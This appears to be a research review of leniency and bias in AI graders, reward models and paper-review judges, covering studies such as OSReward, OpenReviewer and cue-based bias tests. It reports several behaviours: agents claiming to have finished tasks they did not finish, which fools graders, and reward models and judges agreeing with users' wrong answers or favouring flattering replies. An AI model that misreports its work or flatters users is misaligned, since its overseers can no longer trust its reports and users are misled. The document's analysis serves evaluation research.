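The three Skywork models came from the same training pipeline, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of the starting model's influence. The two 8B versions differ by 7 percentage points in how often they chose the user's wrong answer. The two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, which had different training data and methods, differ by 27 points. In this small sample, reward model training mattered more than the choice between two starting models. However, each figure comes from a single training run,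 and each reward model was tested only on questions it had first answered correctly, so the question sets differed slightly.

The DeBERTa reward model was built from a text encoder that never had helpfulness training, so a reward model can favour a mistaken user even when it wasn't built from an assistant. But it chose the user's answer about as often when that answer was wrong as when it was right, so suggestions may simply have disrupted its rankings.

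Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that represents agreement and deleting it. This worked for several simpler biases, but for this one it could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. One would expect this if reward models learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality, as they might from data in which users are mostly right.

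Another possible cause is that language models treat any claim in the prompt as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when the user and an external source supported different wrong answers, language models followed the external source more often. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models also defer to claims in the prompt, so a reward model could inherit this tendency even if its labels never reward agreement. Repeating the test of Fein and colleagues with the wrong answer attributed to a textbook instead of the user would help separate the two explanations. If the reward model favoured the textbook's answer just as often, a learned preference for pleasing users would be an unlikely cause.

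## Tests of whether evaluator training removes leniency

The most direct test of whether training removes leniency is to have an evaluator and the model it was trained from grade the same outputs, then count errors on good and bad outputs separately. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on graders of computer-use agents, which are models that operate websites and programs by clicking and typing.

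### Over-acceptance of failed computer tasks

The grader reads an instruction and a record of the agent's run, then decides whether the agent completed the task. The record contains screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning at each step. Sun and colleagues collected 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, using agents from four model families. Three people labelled each run independently. All three agreed on about 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled the rest. A guessed answer counted as a failure even if it was right, and the graders' prompt included this rule. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

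Sun and colleagues tested 27 general assistants that can read images. Each received the last five screenshots and the full text of each run. The table shows results for six of the assistants. TPR is the share of successful runs an assistant accepted, and TNR is the share of failed runs it rejected.

| Grader | TPR, all runs | TNR, all runs | TPR, hard runs | TNR, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
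| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.5% | 79.2% | 83.7% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Across all 27 graders, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, although the ratio was about two to one for the strongest graders. The set has only 1.3 failures for every success, so the mix of runs explains little of this imbalance. Accepting a run that stopped short of the goal was the most common error for every grader and made up two thirds of all errors. However, four graders had a higher error rate on successes than on failures, and GPT-5.2 rejected more than a quarter of the successes.

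The hard subset contains 284 runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on, and 70% of them are failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate grader at 69.7%, about the same as a grader that rejects every run. Many of these failures look like successes because the agent ends by announcing that it has finished. In one run, the agent had to use a particular terminal command that never appears on the screen, but its own account suggested success. In another, it entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero from nonzero source data.

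Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of the record to find out what graders rely on. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Selecting different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than having the same grader judge the same run again with some randomness.

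Sun and colleagues conclude that graders are lenient because they trust the agent's account over the screen. Graders did depend on the text in the experiment, but their accuracy fell without it, so the text helps them on balance. Removing only the agent's final claim of success would better test whether that claim makes graders lenient. The conclusion is still plausible, because Cai and colleagues found that graders accept more wrong answers about images when a supporting explanation is included.

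### How OS-Shepherd learned to judge

Sun and colleagues then trained two judges, both called OS-Shepherd, from the assistants Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Labeling the test set by hand had taken about 800 hours of work, so they used general assistants to label the training data. Several strong assistants judged each run, with varying numbers of screenshots. A run entered the training set only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest assistants dissented. About 85% of the runs passed this filter, providing 96,600 examples, of which 58.7% were successes.

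The filter removes errors that strong assistants disagree on but keeps the errors they share, which are common. A majority vote of the three best graders was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone, because the three tended to fail on the same runs.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned to reproduce a written judgment for each run, usually one by Gemini 3.1 Pro that agreed with the label. Sun and colleagues report that this stage alone made the 9B model far more accurate than it was before training, mainly by making it less lenient.

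The second stage used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO on about 3,100 runs, most of them failures that look like successes. Sun and colleagues chose runs that the model misjudged in its most probable answer but judged correctly in some random samples, so GRPO had some correct judgments to reinforce. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in the right format 0.1, and a judgment in the wrong format 0. On the hard runs, this stage moved the 9B model further from leniency than the first stage did.

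This stage could make the judge stricter by training it to detect unfinished tasks or by training it to predict failure more often, because most of the examples were failures. The drop in leniency after the first stage is harder to attribute to the mix of examples, because successes outnumbered failures in that stage's data.

### Before and after training

The next table compares each judge with its starting model. Sun and colleagues report the two rates. The last two columns are a separate calculation of discrimination (d′) and criterion (c) from those rates, using the equal-variance formulas.

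| Runs | Model | TPR | TNR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 2.54 | −1.02 |
| All | OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 2.19 | −0.01 |
| All | Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 2.09 | −0.39 |
| All | OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| Hard | Qwen3.5-9B | 97.7% | 14.1% | 0.92 | −1.54 |
| Hard | OS-Shepherd-9B | 66.3% | 57.6% | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Hard | Qwen3.5-35B | 83.7% | 36.9% | 0.65 | −0.66 |
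| Hard | OS-Shepherd-35B | 68.6% | 60.1% | 0.74 | −0.11 |

Training removed nearly all of the 9B model's leniency. Its criterion moved almost exactly to the neutral point, and the share of failures it missed fell from 40% to 14%. On the hard runs, it caught more than half of the failures, up from one in seven. But it also rejected many more successes, including about one in three on the hard runs.

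The two starting models differed considerably in leniency, but after the same training they were almost equally strict. If starting weights had a lasting effect on strictness, the 9B judge should have remained more lenient. But both models are from the Qwen3.5 family, so comparing them cannot reveal leniency that the whole family shares. The trained judges' rates on all runs are close to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepted 90.2% of successes and caught 86.2% of failures. A judge can therefore learn from other assistants' verdicts to be much less lenient than its starting model, provided those assistants are fairly strict.

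The calculation suggests that training mainly moved the criterion, c. For the 9B model, c rose by about 1.0 on all runs and 1.4 on the hard ones, while discrimination, d′, fell slightly. For the 35B model, d′ hardly changed. The average of TPR and TNR rose, from 79.4% to 86.3% for the 9B model on all runs, but a better-placed threshold can raise this average without improving discrimination.

The apparent fall in the 9B model's d′ is much less certain than the change in c. The published percentages imply that the hard runs included only 86 successes, of which the untrained model rejected two. If it had rejected one, its d′ would be about 1.19. If it had rejected four, its d′ would be about 0.60, the same as after training. Its c would be between −1.67 and −1.38 in these cases, still far from the trained judge's −0.11.

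The equal-variance assumption is also doubtful here. Under it, the untrained 9B model has about the same d′ on all runs as Claude Opus 4.8 (2.57), and Qwen3-VL-30B, which accepts more than half of the failures, scores higher than both. Failures probably vary more in apparent quality than successes do, since some are obvious and others look finished. If so, the formula overstates d′ for very lenient graders.

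The untrained and trained 9B models would lie on the same ROC curve if the spread among failures were about 1.4 times the spread among successes for all runs, or about 1.2 times for the hard runs. Training would then have moved the threshold without changing discrimination. Training would have improved discrimination if the ratio were larger and reduced it if the ratio were smaller. In every case, most of the difference between the two models is a change in threshold.

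### Could a threshold do as much?

If training mainly moved the criterion, a stricter threshold on the untrained model might have the same effect. The equal-variance formulas predict that a neutral threshold would give Qwen3.5-9B a TPR and TNR of about 90% on all runs and 68% on the hard ones, slightly better than OS-Shepherd-9B. These predictions are probably too optimistic, for the reasons above.

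Sun and colleagues did not test a confidence threshold on the untrained model. A developer could read the probabilities that the model assigns to "success" and "fail" when it writes its verdict, and accept a run only if the probability of "success" is high enough. But the model has just written an explanation that leads to one of the two words, so it may be almost certain of its verdict on nearly every run, right or wrong. A threshold would then do little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Asking for the verdict before the explanation, or sampling several judgments and accepting a run only if they all agree, might measure the model's doubt better, although sampling takes more compute.

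Some results suggest that assistants may be able to judge runs better than their verdicts indicate. Graders also rated the quality of successful runs, and they ranked these runs more accurately than they rated them. A fair test would use a few hundred labelled runs to choose the untrained model's threshold for success, then compare it with OS-Shepherd on the remaining runs. If they did equally well, the 96,600 training examples would have achieved little that a small calibration set could not. The comparison should also include a prompt that tells the grader to verify completion explicitly, which Sun and colleagues suggest but leave for future work.

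### Other benchmarks, cost and finer ratings

The change in strictness carried over to three benchmarks from other groups, which use human-written programs to check whether a task succeeded. On OSWorld (desktop tasks) and AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than general Qwen assistants, including one with 397 billion parameters. On WebArena, where most runs fail, the untrained 9B model was less accurate than a grader that rejects everything, while the trained model performed about as well as the best commercial assistants.

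Sun and colleagues say that training gives the judge "a relocated operating point" on these benchmarks, with roughly the same balanced accuracy, which agrees with the calculation above. The benchmarks' tasks did not appear in training, but some training runs came from the same software environments, including AndroidWorld's. The results are therefore better evidence of transfer to new tasks than to new settings. The checking programs also make mistakes, so a judge that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

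The trained judge is much cheaper than an equally balanced commercial one. A small reinforcement learning run might need 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. The untrained 9B model costs the same as the trained one, so the saving comes from the model's size. Training made the small model strict enough to be useful, but on the hard runs it is still less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 (60.2% against 69.7%).

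OS-Shepherd was much weaker at rating successful runs for efficiency and for whether every action served the task. On Sun and colleagues' measure, where a grader that always gives the same rating scores 50, OS-Shepherd-9B scored 49.0, the 35B version 56.8 and GPT-5.5 63.5. A judge also loses points for each success it rejects, which accounts for part of the 9B model's low score. General assistants tended to give the top rating for serving the task almost regardless of what the agent had done. Sun and colleagues report that their own models inherited this weakness, although 61% of the training examples included such ratings. A judge can therefore stop accepting failures but remain generous or indiscriminate when it grades the quality of successes.

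### Scores for research papers

OS-Shepherd learned from assistants' verdicts, but peer review allows a test with human labels, because machine learning conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS publish many of their reviews. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) trained all the weights of the assistant Llama 3.1 8B on about 79,000 reviews by confident human reviewers. They then compared the resulting judge with the original Llama model and three other assistants on 400 new papers, converting all scores to a scale from 1 to 10.

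| Reviewer | Average score | Standard deviation | Average distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 1.4 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 | 2.8 | 3.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 1.7 | 2.77 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 0.8 | 2.34 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | 1.2 | – |

Training lowered the 8B model's average score by 2.7 points, to exactly the human average. All the models had the same instructions, so the prompt does not explain the difference. This is strong evidence that training on human reviews can remove an assistant's leniency on average.

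OpenReviewer's match with the human average is much weaker evidence that it can tell good papers from bad ones. A program that gave every paper 5.4 would also match that average. If the papers' average human scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2, this program would be off by about 0.96 points on average (0.8 × 1.2), the same as OpenReviewer's error. Subtracting 2.3 from every GPT-4o score would also match the human average, without any training.

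OpenReviewer probably ranks papers better than a constant score would. On the same assumption about the human scores, two unrelated sets of scores with these standard deviations would differ by about 1.6 points in root mean square. Idahl and Ahmadi report errors with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.85, which gives a root mean square of about 1.3 and implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the human scores. Rounding in the published figures makes the same estimate too uncertain for the general assistants, so it is unclear whether training improved the ranking.

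In *Re²*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured verdicts as well as scores. They collected 19,926 papers in the versions the reviewers originally read, and trained two small assistants on the papers and their reviews. Before training, both assistants accepted every one of 1,000 test papers, of which conferences had accepted about 60%. The next table shows their results after training, along with those of four reviewing models from other groups. The TNR column is calculated from the published figures and gives ranges because the reported accuracy and precision imply slightly different values.

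| Model | Accuracy | TPR | TNR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assistants before training | 60.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 63.2% | 63.7% | 62–66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 62.0% | 62.2% | 62–64% |
| SEA-E | 66.2% | 91.7% | 28–31% |
| DeepReviewer 14B | 67.9% | 84.4% | 34–43% |
| OpenReviewer 8B | 59.8% | 53.6% | 67–69% |
| CycleReviewer 8B | 54.2% | 33.3% | 82–86% |

Training changed the two assistants from judges that never rejected a paper to judges that wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected papers about equally often. Accuracy rose by only two or three points, because accepting everything is already right about 60% of the time on this test set. The average of TPR and TNR rose from 50% to roughly 63%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7. The verdicts before training contain no information about quality, but the untrained assistants might still have scored better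 papers higher. Without comparing how they ranked papers before and after training, we can't tell how much training improved their ability to tell better papers from worse ones.

OpenReviewer was slightly less accurate than a judge that accepts every paper, despite its realistic average score. The four models from other groups differ greatly in strictness, from SEA-E, which accepts most of the bad papers, to CycleReviewer, which rejects two thirds of the good ones. Training a model specifically to review papers therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral criterion. Depending on the training data and method, the model can be too strict or too lenient.

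Zhang and colleagues attribute the untrained assistants' behavior to "a tendency to please humans without criticism". Their experiment does not test this explanation. An assistant that cannot judge research and assumes most papers are good would also accept everything.

### Newer assistants as paper reviewers

The general assistants in these two comparisons are from 2024. Later studies still find generous scores, but no longer from every model. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that assistants rated papers higher overall than human reviewers did, but inflated scores less for papers that people had rated 7 or above. A grader that gives most papers the same fairly high score would produce this pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence that assistants judge good papers more accurately. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found scoring close to this uniform in reviews written entirely by language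 models. Those reviews gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution hardly rose with quality.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 assistants with human reviewers on 898 papers from three conferences. Most of the assistants were too generous. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point below that average at both ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4 mini scored below it at all three conferences.

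*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) shows where on the rating scale newer assistants differ from people. The sample was 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, divided equally among rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers accepted for talks, the more selective category. The table gives the median rating on a scale from 0 to 10, where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

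| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from human reviewers on rejected papers or papers accepted as posters, but they were stricter on papers accepted for talks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was too generous in all three groups. It was almost neutral when grading computer-use runs, so its leniency depends on the task. All three assistants rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. Human reviewers did, but the comparison favours them because the conference used their ratings to make its decisions.

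Newer assistants can also agree closely with human scores while being only modestly good at telling stronger work from weaker. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured agreement on 504 ICLR 2026 papers as 1 minus the distance between two scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 against the average of the human reviewers, while a single human reviewer scored 0.835 against the average of the others. However, a grader can do well on this measure by giving every paper a typical score. Claude's scores predicted which papers ICLR had accepted with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

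Under the equal-variance model, an area of 0.71 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.78. This is close to the 0.7 of the small models trained on *Re²*, but the comparison is rough because the papers were different. Conference decisions depend partly on chance and on which reviewers a paper gets, so even an excellent judge could not predict them perfectly. The large gap between OpenReviewer and general assistants in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how much the same training would improve a current assistant. Some current assistants already give realistic scores, so they mainly need to improve at discrimination.

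### A conflicting estimate for JudgeLM

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared a fine-tuned judge with ten general assistants on a much simpler task. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge used reference answers to decide whether their answers were correct. Human graders agreed with each other about 98% of the time, so when a judge disagreed with the human labels, the judge was nearly always wrong.

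To estimate leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P₊. The two rates are then:

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) P₊

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊)

A P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge is more likely to accept than reject when it guesses. The ten assistants had values from 0.69 to 0.99, while JudgeLM, the fine-tuned judge, had 0.19. On its own, this figure suggests that evaluator training turned a lenient assistant into a strict judge.

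JudgeLM's marks contradict this. It scored eight of the nine models above their human marks and accepted 74.5% of answers on average, while human graders marked 69.8% correct. With the published P_c of 0.68 and P₊ of 0.19, it should have accepted only about 54%. A P₊ of 0.81 would give about 73%, so the published value may be the probability of guessing "incorrect". For GPT-4, the published values predict 70%, close to the 69% it accepted.

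If the correct value is 0.81, JudgeLM was about as lenient as the general assistants. Thakur and colleagues did not test Vicuna, the model JudgeLM was trained from, so the effect of evaluator training on leniency cannot be inferred from either value.

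## Errors that dedicated evaluators share with general assistants

An evaluator can be stricter than the assistant it was built from and still make many of the same mistakes. Decision models behave least like assistants because they write no text, but developers build most of them from assistants, so they are a good place to look for shared mistakes.

### From language model to decision model

Developers turn a language model into a decision model by reading its scores for the option letters instead of having it generate text. *GLiDE* ends the prompt with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be one of the letters.

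If the letters of the K options have scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of option k is:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which developers can fit on separate data. Without this conversion, the probabilities of the allowed answers could sum to less than one, because a language model also gives some probability to every other text (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*). Developers can also replace the language model's own scores with those of a dedicated output layer (*StartLux-Decision*, 2026). The result differs from an ordinary classifier because users name the options with each request (*Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng, 2026).

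Training then lowers the loss −Σ t_k log p_k, where t_k is the target probability of option k. In Geuter and colleagues' recipe, most of the improvement came from the LoRA adapters, and training only the correction to the letter scores helped little or not at all. Training therefore mainly changed how the model represents a request rather than how it turns that representation into an answer.

For questions from public datasets, the training target is the average of the dataset's label and the teacher model's probability. Suppose the label marks a reply as wrong, but a lenient teacher gives it a 0.9 probability of being right. The target is then 0.45, so the model learns to reject the reply, but only narrowly. For the 60,219 questions that language models wrote, the target comes from the teacher alone, so no other label offsets its leniency.

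Their serving code also moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts the same outputs as one of 0.5, and only thresholds above about 0.8 make the grader stricter.

### Bias tests on the same prompts

Lukassen and colleagues gave eight decision models and seven general assistants the same pairwise comparisons. Each of their twelve tests changes a comparison, and in eleven of them the change should not affect the verdict. For example, one test adds a fake citation to an answer, and another adds a sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse answer. The twelfth test breaks the better answer's reasoning, so the verdict should change.

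Some judges change their verdicts even when they receive the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore take the share of verdicts that change with the cue, subtract the share that change on a plain repetition, and call the difference the excess. If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts with a fake citation and 10 on a repetition, its excess is 16. They count a bias only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 5 verdicts per 100.

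By this rule, each decision model is biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. The next table shows how many judges of each kind are biased in each of seven tests. In each of the other five, at most one judge of either kind is biased.

| Change to the comparison | Decision models (of 8) | Assistants from 2026 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in one answer | 8 | 5 |
| Order of the answers swapped | 8 | 0 |
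| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 5 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 7 | 3 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Worse answer attributed to a famous model | 3 | 0 |
| Padding on the better answer | 3 | 5 |

Across all twelve tests, the median decision model changed an average of 11.5 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, and the median 2026 assistant changed 9.7. Emotional tone had the largest effect on both. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered median accuracy from 99% to 42% for the decision models and from 97% to 30% for the assistants. Part of this drop may be justified, because both answers in that test are correct and differ mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite can reduce.

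The two kinds of judge also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When a judge of one kind changed its verdict, a judge of the other kind did so 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge did not. Two decision models overlapped about as much with each other (26% and 10%).

Lukassen and colleagues also estimated how easily each prompt changes verdicts, separately for decision models and the 2026 assistants, adjusting for differences between judges and tests. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.95. This correlation is between estimates for each prompt, not single verdicts, so it can be very high even though two judges often differ on a given prompt.

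All these tests compare pairs of answers, so they do not measure leniency. The claimed-majority test comes closest to doing so, because it measures how readily a judge goes along with someone else's opinion of an answer.

### One starting model, two decision models

Two of the decision models, Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, started as Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the assistants in the study. The next table compares the three judges' excess, in verdicts per 100.

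| Change to the comparison | Qwen3.8-27B | Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in one answer | 35 | 29 | 29 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Order of the answers swapped | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Padding on the better answer | 10 | 2 | 6 |

After the conversion, the reactions to tone and citations remained, and the reaction to padding weakened. The effect of a claimed majority more than quadrupled.

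The excess can understate the bias of an inconsistent judge, because a chance change sometimes undoes a change that the cue caused. Qwen changes about 9 of 100 verdicts on a repetition, while the other two almost never do. This inconsistency explains why Clef has a larger excess than Qwen when the answers swap places, since both models changed about 14–15% of their verdicts in that test. It does not explain the result for claimed majorities, because chance changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in the share of verdicts for the supposedly popular answer. That share rose by 9 percentage points for Qwen, 26 for the Decider and 27 for Clef.

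Qwen and the two decision models differ in more than their training, however. Qwen wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while the decision models answered immediately. Writing an explanation first gives a judge a chance to dismiss a cue. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity does not measure accuracy and then chose the better answer.

The layout of the request also matters. Lukassen and colleagues tried the same text in a second format, with separate fields for each answer and for the claim about the majority. The share of verdicts that Clef changed fell from 27% to 7%, while the Decider's fell only from 26% to 20%. Most of Clef's added bias therefore depends on how the request presents the claim. Converting a model into a decision model can add a bias, but this study cannot show that training causes it. Reading the untrained Qwen's letter scores on the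 same prompts, without an explanation, would show how much bias training adds.

### Bias in fine-tuned judges and reward models

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on twelve kinds of bias. They either rewrote pairs of answers so that a misleading cue favoured the worse one, or added the cue to the prompt. They then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong once the cue was present. The last column of the next table covers only answers that agree with or flatter the user. The reward models score one answer at a time, so three of the twelve biases do not apply to them.

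| Judge | Kind | Accuracy without cues | Correct verdicts lost, all cues | Correct verdicts lost, agreement or flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General assistant | 83.9% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General assistant | 83.4% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General assistant | 71.8% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General assistant | 69.1% | 35.2% | 39.7% |
| Selene 1 Mini 8B | Fine-tuned judge | 75.2% | 23.9% | 30.0% |
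| JudgeLM 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 53.4% | 31.6% | 38.8% |
| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned judge | 65.6% | 38.5% | 50.3% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 45.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 13.7% |
| RB2, pretrained Llama 8B | Reward model | 79.3% | 26.6% | 18.8% |
| RB2, Llama 8B assistant | Reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 19.8% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general assistants resist bias better than fine-tuned judges, and suggest that the assistants' size and knowledge help. Size and age may explain the whole difference. The most robust assistants are much larger than the fine-tuned judges, three of which date from 2023 or 2024, and the small assistant Qwen2.5 7B was more easily swayed than Selene, a fine-tuned judge. In the one comparison where both graders had the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned judge was also more robust,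 with Selene losing 23.9% of its correct verdicts and the Llama assistant losing 31.6%.

The two RB2 reward models offer a rough test of whether helpfulness training affects bias toward answers that agree with or flatter the user. One started from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and the other from the assistant version. Such answers misled the two models almost equally often, at 18.8% and 19.8%. Each rate is based on roughly 250 verdicts, so chance could easily explain the one-point gap. The earlier helpfulness training made no visible difference to this bias, although a single pair of models is not enough to rule out a small effect.

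Changing the training data had a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that carried the misleading cues, and trained Qwen2.5 7B to reject them. The share of correct verdicts the model lost fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after training without these examples.

However, the trained judge was more accurate with the cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). It may have learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer, since the added answers that carried them were always wrong. Lukassen and colleagues warn that a judge that marks answers down for a cue looks robust if a benchmark puts the cue only on worse answers. Putting the same cues on the better answers would show whether the trained judge ignores them or is biased against them.

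### Repeated errors against human labels

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges on single texts with human labels. Jev, the Decider and three assistants (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) graded the same 5,003 items, each a text and one criterion. The texts include learners' essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. The items come from nine panels, two with yes/no criteria and seven that mostly use rating scales.

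For each of the seven rating panels, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 items that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The three assistants gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would have. This baseline is the rate at which each assistant gives the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label, so it accounts for general biases such as scoring everything one level too low.

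Across all of Jev's errors, the overlap exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six panels and by 9 on the seventh. The judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven panels. On HelpSteer2, a panel of chatbot replies, their average agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A second grade from an assistant therefore adds little. In a cascade, Jev grades everything and passes its uncertain verdicts to an assistant. With these three assistants, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the test labels. The assistants repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and a cascade never passes on those verdicts. Larger assistants and more reasoning did not change this pattern.

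### Strictness on rating scales

General assistants and decision models can grade more harshly than people do. In this study, Jev and all three assistants gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of the seven rating panels. The difference was largest on ELLIPSE, a panel of essays by learners of English. Human raters placed 36.3% of its items in the top two of five levels, but neither Jev nor any assistant placed more than 4.2% there.

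However, a low average does not show that a judge catches bad work, because a judge that is reluctant to give top scores would also have one. Rao and Callison-Burch list this reluctance among the possible causes, along with overly literal reading and conventions that the human raters had learned but the rubrics omitted. The judges also look somewhat stricter than they are because nearly half of the ELLIPSE labels fell midway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up.

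The Decider, by contrast, scored below the human raters on four panels and above them on three when it chose among named levels. On ELLIPSE, it exactly matched the human label 47.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for Jev and 14.1–29.8% for the assistants. In a second format, which rounds the probability-weighted average of the levels, it reached 51.0%, close to the human raters' 51.4% agreement with one another.

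The assistants repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if their errors were independent. The exception was ELLIPSE, where the assistants were wrong on the same items but often gave even lower scores than the Decider.

A decision model built from an assistant can be closer to human standards than the assistants it was compared with. The study did not include the untrained Qwen3.8-27B, so it is unclear whether training made the difference. The Decider's training data also include ratings from HelpSteer2, which may help explain its lead on that panel.

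### Weights, labels and pretraining data

Starting weights are one possible reason for the overlap. Reward models keep some of their starting model's values, and the Decider and Clef both kept Qwen's reactions to tone and citations. But shared starting weights cannot explain why decision models overlap as much with assistants from other companies as with one another, even though five of the eight come from the Qwen family. Across the twelve bias tests, Jev's pattern was the closest to that of the 2026 assistants, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Tev1, which keeps its language model's output layer and answers with a letter, was the least similar, at 0.38. With only eight models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that designing a decision model more like an assistant does not make its biases more similar to an assistant's.

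Dedicated evaluators can also come to share assistants' errors by training on their labels. OS-Shepherd, for example, learned from assistants' verdicts. Perplexity's training code for the Decider uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger relative of Luna, to label synthetic questions. About 85% of the Decider's 626,033 training examples come from a collection of existing datasets, and Perplexity does not state how many examples are synthetic. If Sol's labels influence which errors the Decider makes, Luna should repeat more of those errors than equally accurate assistants from Google or DeepSeek do.

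In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that an assistant's habits can pass to another model through training data and affect later grading. They trained copies of pretrained models (the students) on replies written by different assistants (the teachers), then had the teachers compare the students. Judges often favoured the student trained on their own replies, and the leakage score measures how strongly. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the score is 20%.

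| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's replies | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

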